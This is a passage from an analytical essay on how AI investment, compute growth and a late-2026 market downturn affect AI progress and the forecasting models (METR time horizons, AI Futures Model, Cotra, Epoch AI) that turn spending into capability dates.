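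The $3 trillion is a poor measure of yearly spending, because some of the leases run for 30 years. Meta has signed future data-centre leases worth nearly $400 billion. If they all ran for 30 years, they would cost about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of its 2026 capital budget. The total also includes some consumer hardware and media content and leaves out existing leases and debts, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

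The boom has become more fragile because it relies less on the profits of dominant companies, which are the steadiest way to fund research. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, writes that the boom now depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets", and technology shares fell sharply that autumn. The companies remain very profitable, however, and could cut their building plans before they ran out of money. Demand for their products is also growing, with Google's quarterly cloud revenue more than doubling in a year to $30.7 billion.

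### What the money bought

In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave one of the few direct accounts from inside a laboratory of how investment affects progress, which the news site Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". Google DeepMind's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, but one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

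This account is useful but not a clean test, because the company changed both things at once and measured the result on its own index. The steady trend is also hard to reconcile with capital spending that doubled in a year. Each further step in ability may cost more than the last, so that spending has to keep growing quickly just to hold the pace. Many of the new machines also probably serve customers or sit in data centres that are not yet running.

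The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the spending on data centres as a bet that computing power will continue to matter. It found that larger training runs were still producing better models, but more of the recent gains came from work after the initial training, including letting a model do more calculation before it answers.

### How agents came back

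Useful software agents were a by-product of this spending. In 2017, Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. OpenAI and others then trained larger and larger transformers to predict the next word in a text, and sold them for writing, search and conversation.

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games and websites on which programs could learn to use a computer by trial and error. The programs could not read, so they had to find out what a button did by clicking it thousands of times. The project made little progress, and OpenAI moved on to other work.

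A language model has already learned from its training text what a button marked "Add to basket" does. To turn one into an agent, a programmer describes the goal and the available actions in plain words. The model writes an action, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text so that the model can choose the next action. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning between actions. They tested it on the kind of errand that General Magic had promised in 1994 to automate, shopping in a simulated store with more than a million real products. With only one or two worked examples, their agent succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than programs trained specifically for the task.

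Early agents were unreliable. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 real bugs and feature requests from software projects, and the best model resolved about 2 per cent. Two years later the best agents resolved about 80 per cent of a screened and somewhat easier subset of 500. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026 the best agents often finished jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

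The agent research of the 1990s and 2000s contributed surprisingly little to modern agents. They mostly read the same web pages people do, so they hardly need DARPA's language for labelling web data. A larger budget for agent research in 2005 probably would not have helped much. Money did matter once language models were good enough, because companies then trained them on the kind of long tasks agents do.

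### Laboratories with fewer chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories have therefore worked with less compute than their American rivals, which makes them the closest thing to a comparison group.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $5.6 million, though DeepSeek noted that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. V3 matched or beat the largest version of Llama 3.1 on most tests, which Meta had trained with about 31 million chip-hours, 11 times as many. V3 also beat the original GPT-4, which was 21 months older and had cost about 14 times as much to train.

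If no funder had been willing to pay more than $6 million for a training run, but methods had improved at the same speed, GPT-4's level of ability would have arrived about two years late. If only chips had improved, the necessary 14-fold saving would have taken nine or ten years, since Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys on graphics chips doubles about every two and a half years. The delay would probably have been between these two estimates, because the boom also paid for many of the better methods.

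DeepSeek's later models have stayed close to the leaders. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, claims that V4 beats all earlier open models on reasoning tests and equals the best closed ones on many measures. The report compared V4 with models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos by then. 巨潮WAVE cites an unnamed study that put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests of V4.1-Flash, released in September, suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability.

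Chinese laboratories benefit from American spending, which may help explain why the lag is only eight months despite such a large difference in resources. Some train their models on answers generated by more capable ones, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making this harder, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the new safeguards partly explain a delay to the next flagship model of Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory. If the safeguards slowed Z.AI, then American spending accounted for part of its earlier speed.

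The Chinese laboratories' compute is uncertain too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems in July 2026 with comparatively limited computing resources. A White House official then alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the allegation is right, K3 is weaker evidence of what a laboratory can do with few chips.

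Chinese laboratories had been renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, and an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. This forecast is direct evidence that compute limits the pace of a capable team, but it was reported by unnamed people and concerns a complete cut-off that had not happened. Less frequent releases might also each bring a larger improvement, so progress might not slow as much as the release schedule.

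This comparison does not isolate the effect of money. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese laboratories had investors and skilled staff but could not buy the chips they wanted, whereas a laboratory in a funding bust would lose staff as well. Selection is also a problem, because the laboratories with few chips that people write about are the ones that succeeded. The comparison suggests that a follower can reach an existing level of ability cheaply and soon, but it does not show how quickly anyone would have reached that level first without the large budgets.

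### Has the boom narrowed research?

The boom has drawn new AI researchers into industry. According to the Stanford AI Index, 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2011 and 42 per cent to universities. By 2022, 71 per cent went to industry and 20 per cent to universities. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. In 2021 American federal agencies outside defence gave universities about $1.5 billion for AI research, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI.

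AI's share of computer science publications has also grown. The AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013, or 22 per cent of the computer science total, and 242,000 in 2023, or 42 per cent. Publications in the rest of computer science therefore fell slightly, from roughly 370,000 to 340,000. Some of this shift is probably due to relabelling, since researchers who avoid the term "AI" during a bust have reason to use it during a boom.

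Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found in *A narrowing of AI research?* that the variety of topics in AI papers stopped growing in the mid-2010s, although the number of papers kept rising. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and attracted more citations. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, on health and on the social effects of AI.

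*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva et al., 2023) examined about 17,000 papers on language models and found that most of those from 2023 had a first author who was new to the subject. Researchers were evidently moving in quickly from other areas. Companies' share of the papers had fallen, largely because Google and other big firms were publishing less. When companies fund a boom, they can therefore slow research by keeping results private, even while paying for more of them.

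Hardware has a similar effect. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware available at the time. Graphics chips and their successors suit ordinary neural networks but are poor at many other kinds of calculation. The capsule network, an alternative design that Hinton proposed in 2017, ran slowly on these chips and never became common. Chipmakers now design for the transformer, so a rival method may need a very patient funder before anyone can test it at full size.

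Some older approaches have also gained from the boom. In 2024 Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a program that applies hand-written rules of geometry. The program derives everything it can from a diagram, and if that doesn't solve the problem, the model suggests a new point or line to draw. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program solved 10. Researchers building rule-based systems in the 1980s had wanted this kind of help in deciding what to try next.

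Funding probably didn't cause all of the narrowing, either. Deep learning beat its rivals on images, speech and translation between 2012 and 2016, when budgets were still small, and researchers would have moved towards it anyway. The money then made the move faster and harder to reverse. It is most likely to harm approaches that need ten years of little-noticed work, as neural networks did in Toronto, because people who might have worked on them can now earn far more working on language models.

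## How forecasting models turn spending into dates

Several groups publish forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all of a programmer's work. Most of these forecasts depend on an assumption about future spending, though readers often have to look for it among the technical details. The models behind them usually combine four inputs:

- a spending path, meaning how much money goes into training and research each year
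- the price of chips, which sets how many operations a dollar buys
- algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same result with less compute
- a required level of effective compute, at which AI reaches the ability in question

Effective compute is the compute a company buys multiplied by the gain from better methods:

effective compute = dollars × operations per dollar × algorithmic multiplier

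If a new method needs a third of the compute for the same result, the algorithmic multiplier triples. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the required level.

Suppose the required level of effective compute is 10,000 times today's. Spending triples every year, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, and better methods make each operation 3.5 times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows almost 14-fold a year and reaches the required level in about three and a half years. If spending stops growing while the other two factors continue, it takes about six years. But researchers find better methods partly through experiments, which also need compute. If progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth, it takes about 18 years.

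A forecaster therefore has to decide what will happen to spending, and also how far algorithmic progress depends on it.

### What the models assume about spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a human brain. The report's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of American GDP, then grow only as fast as the economy. One per cent of GDP is now about $300 billion, roughly eight doublings from $1 billion, so spending would reach that limit in the early 2040s. The $1 billion assumption was reasonable, since Grok 4's final training run in 2025 cost about half that much.

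Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses the way language models improve as they grow to estimate how much compute a model would need before readers could not tell long passages of its writing from a person's. Users choose how fast spending grows and what share of the economy it can reach. In both Cotra's report and the Direct Approach, spending follows a preset path regardless of how much AI turns out to be worth, so disappointing products cannot reduce it.

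Tom Davidson's takeoff model, also from 2023, does let results affect spending, but only by raising it. Spending grows moderately until AI can do a noticeable share of economically useful work, when investors "wake up" and spending grows much faster. AI also gradually takes over research tasks, which speeds up progress. With Davidson's settings, the model forecast artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. With more recent data on compute and algorithms, the forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

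GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates spending instead of assuming it. It finds the level of investment that would be best for the economy over the long run, and its median settings give a date of 2034. The calculation also implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Real investors do not know in advance what AI will be worth, and booms and busts come largely from their changing guesses.

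The AI Futures Model was built by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its December 2025 version estimates the required level from a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Compute and staff numbers follow paths fixed in advance, and both grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. Lowering these paths accounted for about one year of the five-year delay in the forecast for fully automated coding since the April version.

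Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Compute in the model grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and growth then falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058, roughly following the AI Futures path. The median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress "hits a wall". Part of that wall is slower growth in compute and staff from around 2030, so the forecast depends on continued investment.

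At least one other setting affects the dates in these models more than investment does. Kwa points out that changing only one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, can move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### From compute to time horizon

The task-length trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each software task in a set, then has AI agents attempt the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve for each agent, showing the chance of success against the length of the task. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

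From 2019 to 2025 the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how that trend would change if compute grew more slowly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They concluded that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, the total used for training and experiments. Below, g stands for a growth rate, such as doublings per year.

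1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the algorithmic multiplier A. So Y = F(A × C), where F is an unknown function.
2. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Then g(Y) = γ × [g(A) + g(C)].
3. Researchers improve methods by running experiments, which use compute E. A standard economic model of ideas says that A rises each year by an amount proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have gone.
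4. If E grows steadily, g(A) settles at the rate where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. That happens when g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). If methods improved more slowly than this, the fraction would rise and speed them up.
5. If training and experiments both use compute that grows at the rate g, then g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

In the data, the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been steady too. If γ and λ/β stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

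Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. The horizon then grows at about 89 per cent of compute's growth rate (0.454 × 1.95). For the horizon to double every seven months, compute must therefore double about every six months, nearly quadrupling each year.

In step 3, compute is the only input to better methods. This assumption largely determines how much a spending slowdown matters. If algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

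### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both come in several sizes, and each family uses nearly the same training methods at every size. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, and the lines should have the same slope.

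They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after accounting for differences between model families and benchmarks.

The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9 per cent, though the results still curved somewhat away from the line.

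The test supports the link between effective compute and the horizon, at least for two families and within the range of abilities they covered. It doesn't show whether more experimental compute produces better methods faster, because it held the methods fixed. The main evidence that more compute has this effect is that compute and algorithms both improved steadily over the same years, which would also have happened if neither caused the other.

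The same framework gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.7 times a year, and at γ = 0.454 this requires effective compute to double 3.8 times a year. If compute itself doubles twice a year, better methods must supply the other 1.8 doublings, a factor of about 3.5 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a factor of about 2 to 37. Kwa's model starts from a factor of 5 a year, while Cotra assumed in 2020 that better methods would halve the compute needed only every two to three years, a factor of about 1.3 a year. Newer models give earlier dates partly because they assume faster algorithmic progress.

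### Why later milestones slip more

Suppose the best agent has a horizon of five hours, the horizon doubles every seven months, and the growth rate of compute halves after 14 months. By then the horizon has doubled twice, to 20 hours. Under the proportional rule, each later doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

| Milestone | Doublings | Steady compute growth | Growth halves after 14 months | Delay |
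|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a work week) | 3 | 21 months | 28 months | 7 months |
| 160 hours (about a work month) | 5 | 35 months | 56 months | 21 months |
| 1,280 hours (about eight work months) | 8 | 56 months | 98 months | 42 months |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than nearby ones because more of the doublings they require happen after it begins. The delay is also longer when a forecaster requires higher reliability, because the 80 per cent horizon is behind the 50 per cent horizon and needs more doublings at the slower pace to reach the same milestone.

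Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this forecast, compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–30 rate afterwards and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent success then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend, and a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success arrives seven years later than on the trend. OpenAI's forecast did not include a crash, so these delays come only from slower growth in compute.

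### Staff and diminishing returns

The basic version leaves out research staff. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which staff and compute both contribute to better methods, with staff accounting for about two-thirds. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In the example above, the one-month horizon would then take 52 months instead of 56. The difference is small because staff had been growing much more slowly than compute and so contributed less to past progress. If hiring slowed along with compute, the result would be the same as in the basic version.

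The bend in the Llama and Qwen data matters more. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve in which γ falls as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute adds less to the horizon than the last. The fit improved only slightly, to 97.2 per cent, but the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The researchers treat their main results as a lower bound if returns do diminish.

A falling γ would also make the horizon grow more slowly even if compute growth held steady. The opposite has happened since 2024.

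### Horizons that sped up without more compute

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an early 2026 update to the measurements, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. Under the proportional rule, compute's growth rate should have roughly doubled. But by Whitfill and colleagues' own figures, OpenAI's compute kept growing at much the same rate through 2025.

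The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies used little compute for it before 2024. A laboratory that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise its total by only 9 per cent. At a 10 per cent share, another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. The post and the December version of the AI Futures Model both forecast that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large part of training compute.

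Some of the change may come from the way METR measures horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best agents passed a 30-minute horizon around the end of 2024, so this could explain fast growth before then but not since.

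It also weakens the proportional rule, which assumes every doubling of the horizon needs the same increase in effective compute. If some doublings are easier than others, a steady trend on the chart could hide an unsteady relationship between effective compute and the horizon.

### The 2026 measurements

Forecasts made early in 2026 quickly fell behind. In January, when the longest 50 per cent horizon measured so far was about five hours, Cotra, now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling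 time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and moved its median dates for automated coding more than a year earlier.

METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a set of tests that included longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon grew from five hours to a 40-hour week in less than a year, whereas doubling every seven months would have taken 21 months. If the current pace continued, the horizon would reach one month around the middle of 2027. The earlier projections had put that in 2029 based on the simple trend, and in 2033 allowing for slower compute growth.

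These results show that the projected dates were too late, but they do not test the projected effect of a slowdown, because OpenAI's forecast does not have compute growth slowing until about 2028. If progress continues at its current speed until then, the slowdown will delay milestones well beyond a one-month horizon. The horizon's growth rate might still be proportional to that of compute, but with a faster starting rate. In that case, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2.

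Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's main test suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 before the update that METR (2026) described in January. METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The analysis did not test for the bias that would arise if METR had used more skilled people to time the longer tasks.

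Success on tests may also overstate what agents can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside two companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the current pace and almost three years at the older one. Forecasts about real work therefore require more doublings than forecasts about benchmarks, so they depend more on future investment. The exact gap is uncertain because Naam's comparison mixes different kinds of task and ways of judging success.

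### AI that does the research

Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more compute. Their result no longer applies if AI labour becomes the main source of better methods.

METR looked for signs of this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

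Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when the comparison included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the company's faster progress. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stayed fixed, research labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, but if compute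 doubled too, a twofold gain in labour would be enough. Once the extra compute is counted, AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of the speed-up.

If Tadepalli is right, the pace still depends heavily on spending. Even if METR is right, compute would still matter, because AI systems that do research run on chips and a company with less compute could run fewer of them. The proportional rule probably overstates the effect of a slowdown once AI does much of the research, but the effect is unlikely to disappear.

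The AI Futures Project treated METR's findings as a major surprise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

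A forecast for 2027 depends very little on what investors do in 2028, and companies have already ordered most of the compute they will use next year. If progress is slower than these forecasts suggest, as it may be if METR's estimate is too high, the spending assumption matters again.

### Construction takes time

Compute growth may slow even if investors remain enthusiastic, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated the wait at each scale of investment:

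| What the laboratory has to do | Compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

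Epoch AI estimates that the wait for new compute grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. It also expects investors to expand in roughly tenfold steps and check the returns on each before paying for the next, so a longer wait delays every later decision. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. It would reach $1 trillion around 2030 at that rate, but around 2035 with the longer waits.

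If spending took ten years instead of about five to grow by the same amount, its growth rate would roughly halve. Chips would keep improving, perhaps 1.3-fold a year, so growth in operations would fall by about a third. Under the proportional rule, a seven-month doubling time would become nearly 11 months, even if investors stayed confident. Laboratories could keep training runs growing at the old pace for a year or two by giving them a larger share of their compute.

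There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years. The largest technology companies have also signed contracts for years ahead instead of waiting for the returns on each step before ordering the next. Epoch AI concedes that the waits might lengthen only half as fast as it expects, but it doubts that companies can shorten them enough to prevent a slowdown.

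Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that trends in compute, energy and investment can all continue until 2030, and it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. The forecasters disagree mainly about when growth will slow and whether AI will be doing enough of the research by then to make up for the slowdown.

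## What an investment downturn would do to AI timelines

Most forecasting models assume that spending on compute never falls, although AI booms have usually ended with a fall. AI share prices dropped sharply in autumn 2026, so researchers can follow a shock as it happens.

Lower share prices can slow research indirectly. They make it harder for companies to raise money, so companies may cut capital spending, which later leaves researchers with less compute and delays results.

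| Step | Rough lag | What can absorb the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices to financing | days to a few months | profits, cash in the bank |
| Financing to capital spending | three months to a year | contracts already signed |
| Capital spending to research compute | six months to three years | chips already installed |
| Research compute to results | three months to a year | better methods, AI systems that do research |

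The third lag is based on Epoch AI's estimates of building times, and the others are guesses. The lags add up to between one and about five years. A laboratory that rents its chips on short contracts could be affected sooner.

### Share prices and financing

In 2026 lenders became cautious before shareholders did. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). The size of the building programme may partly explain their caution. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6 per cent of American GDP, compared with peaks of 2.2 per cent for the railways and 1.1 per cent for the internet and telecoms.

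On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 per cent during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt also reached a record high. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out.

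The midterm elections set off the fall in tech stocks. According to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026), American voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centres two days earlier, and investors expected the Democrats' victory to slow construction.

A second shock came on 4 December. OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue (a recent period's sales extended to a full year) of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and 20 per cent below its own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Nvidia's shares fell about 8 per cent that day and CoreWeave's 12 per cent.

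OpenAI has no profits to fall back on. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, or about 17 months if the rate doubled. OpenAI is struggling to raise another $20 billion, even after lowering its target.

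Its main rival, Anthropic, had no such trouble. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing ever. A few weeks later, its shares were trading 45 per cent above their listing price. Investors were becoming choosier, but they were still willing to fund frontier research in the month of the sell-off.

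The largest technology companies could cut their AI budgets long before they run short of money, because shareholders reward them for it. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 per cent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

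### Have spending plans changed?

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had not cut their spending plans by early December. At the end of October, Meta even raised the bottom of its 2026 range by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). But all four published their plans before the November fall. They normally report again in late January, when their 2027 budgets will give the first clear evidence of whether they are cutting back.

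SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has already cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. It blamed slower revenue growth at the leading laboratories, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' spending up to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, or about 40 per cent. It cut its forecast of Microsoft's data-centre spending by 11 per cent and of Amazon's by only 2 per cent, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成*. The forecast fell most for the neoclouds, as one would expect of companies that rely on borrowed money. Bloomberg Intelligence still expects spending by neoclouds and the big cloud companies to grow by about 40 per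 cent in 2027, but by only 7 to 9 per cent in 2028.

Some of these cuts have little to do with investors' mood, because permits and local opposition also delay projects. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters. In that case, an election in November 2026 would have its main effect on compute two years later.

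Demand for computing has held up so far. Thoelcke (2026) writes in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that companies that rent out chips reported having customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their spending forecasts. The largest companies have also signed more than $3 trillion of commitments, which should keep construction going for a while.

Signed contracts, however, depend on customers being able to pay. The investor Steve Eisman warned that if OpenAI or Anthropic could not meet its infrastructure commitments, the trouble could spread through the supply chain. 卓 and 陈 (2026) reported his warning in *“钱”途未卜？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They added that analysts at the investment bank Evercore thought the Federal Reserve might have to raise interest rates at each of its next two meetings. That would make borrowing more expensive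 at a bad time.

### How much compute would a cut remove?

A company whose compute doubles every year bought half of its current compute in the past year. Suppose it has 100 units at the end of 2026, including 50 added that year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before. If it halves its spending in 2027, it still adds 32.5 units (25 × 1.3), and its total grows by almost a third. Retiring every chip it owned at the end of 2021 would remove only about 3 units.

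A deep cut therefore slows the growth of compute without shrinking it. The table continues the example for three years.

| Spending on chips | Compute at the end of 2029 | Behind the first row by |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to keep doubling compute every year | 800 | – |
| Grows 40 per cent in 2027, then 8 per cent a year | about 500 | 8 months |
| Halves in 2027 and stays there | about 230 | 22 months |

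The middle row roughly follows Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast and assumes that growth in 2029 matches growth in 2028. The bottom row is a severe bust. If results keep pace with research compute, as the proportional rule implies, they would fall behind by about the same number of months. The delay would be shorter if AI systems were doing much of the research by then. It would also begin later than the table suggests, because companies would still receive chips they had already ordered.

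Laboratories can also move chips from serving users to research. Raising research's share from a half to two-thirds would increase research compute by a third, equal to about five months of growth. They can do this only once or twice, and a laboratory short of cash may have to move chips from research to serving users to bring in revenue.

### How sensitive is progress to investment?

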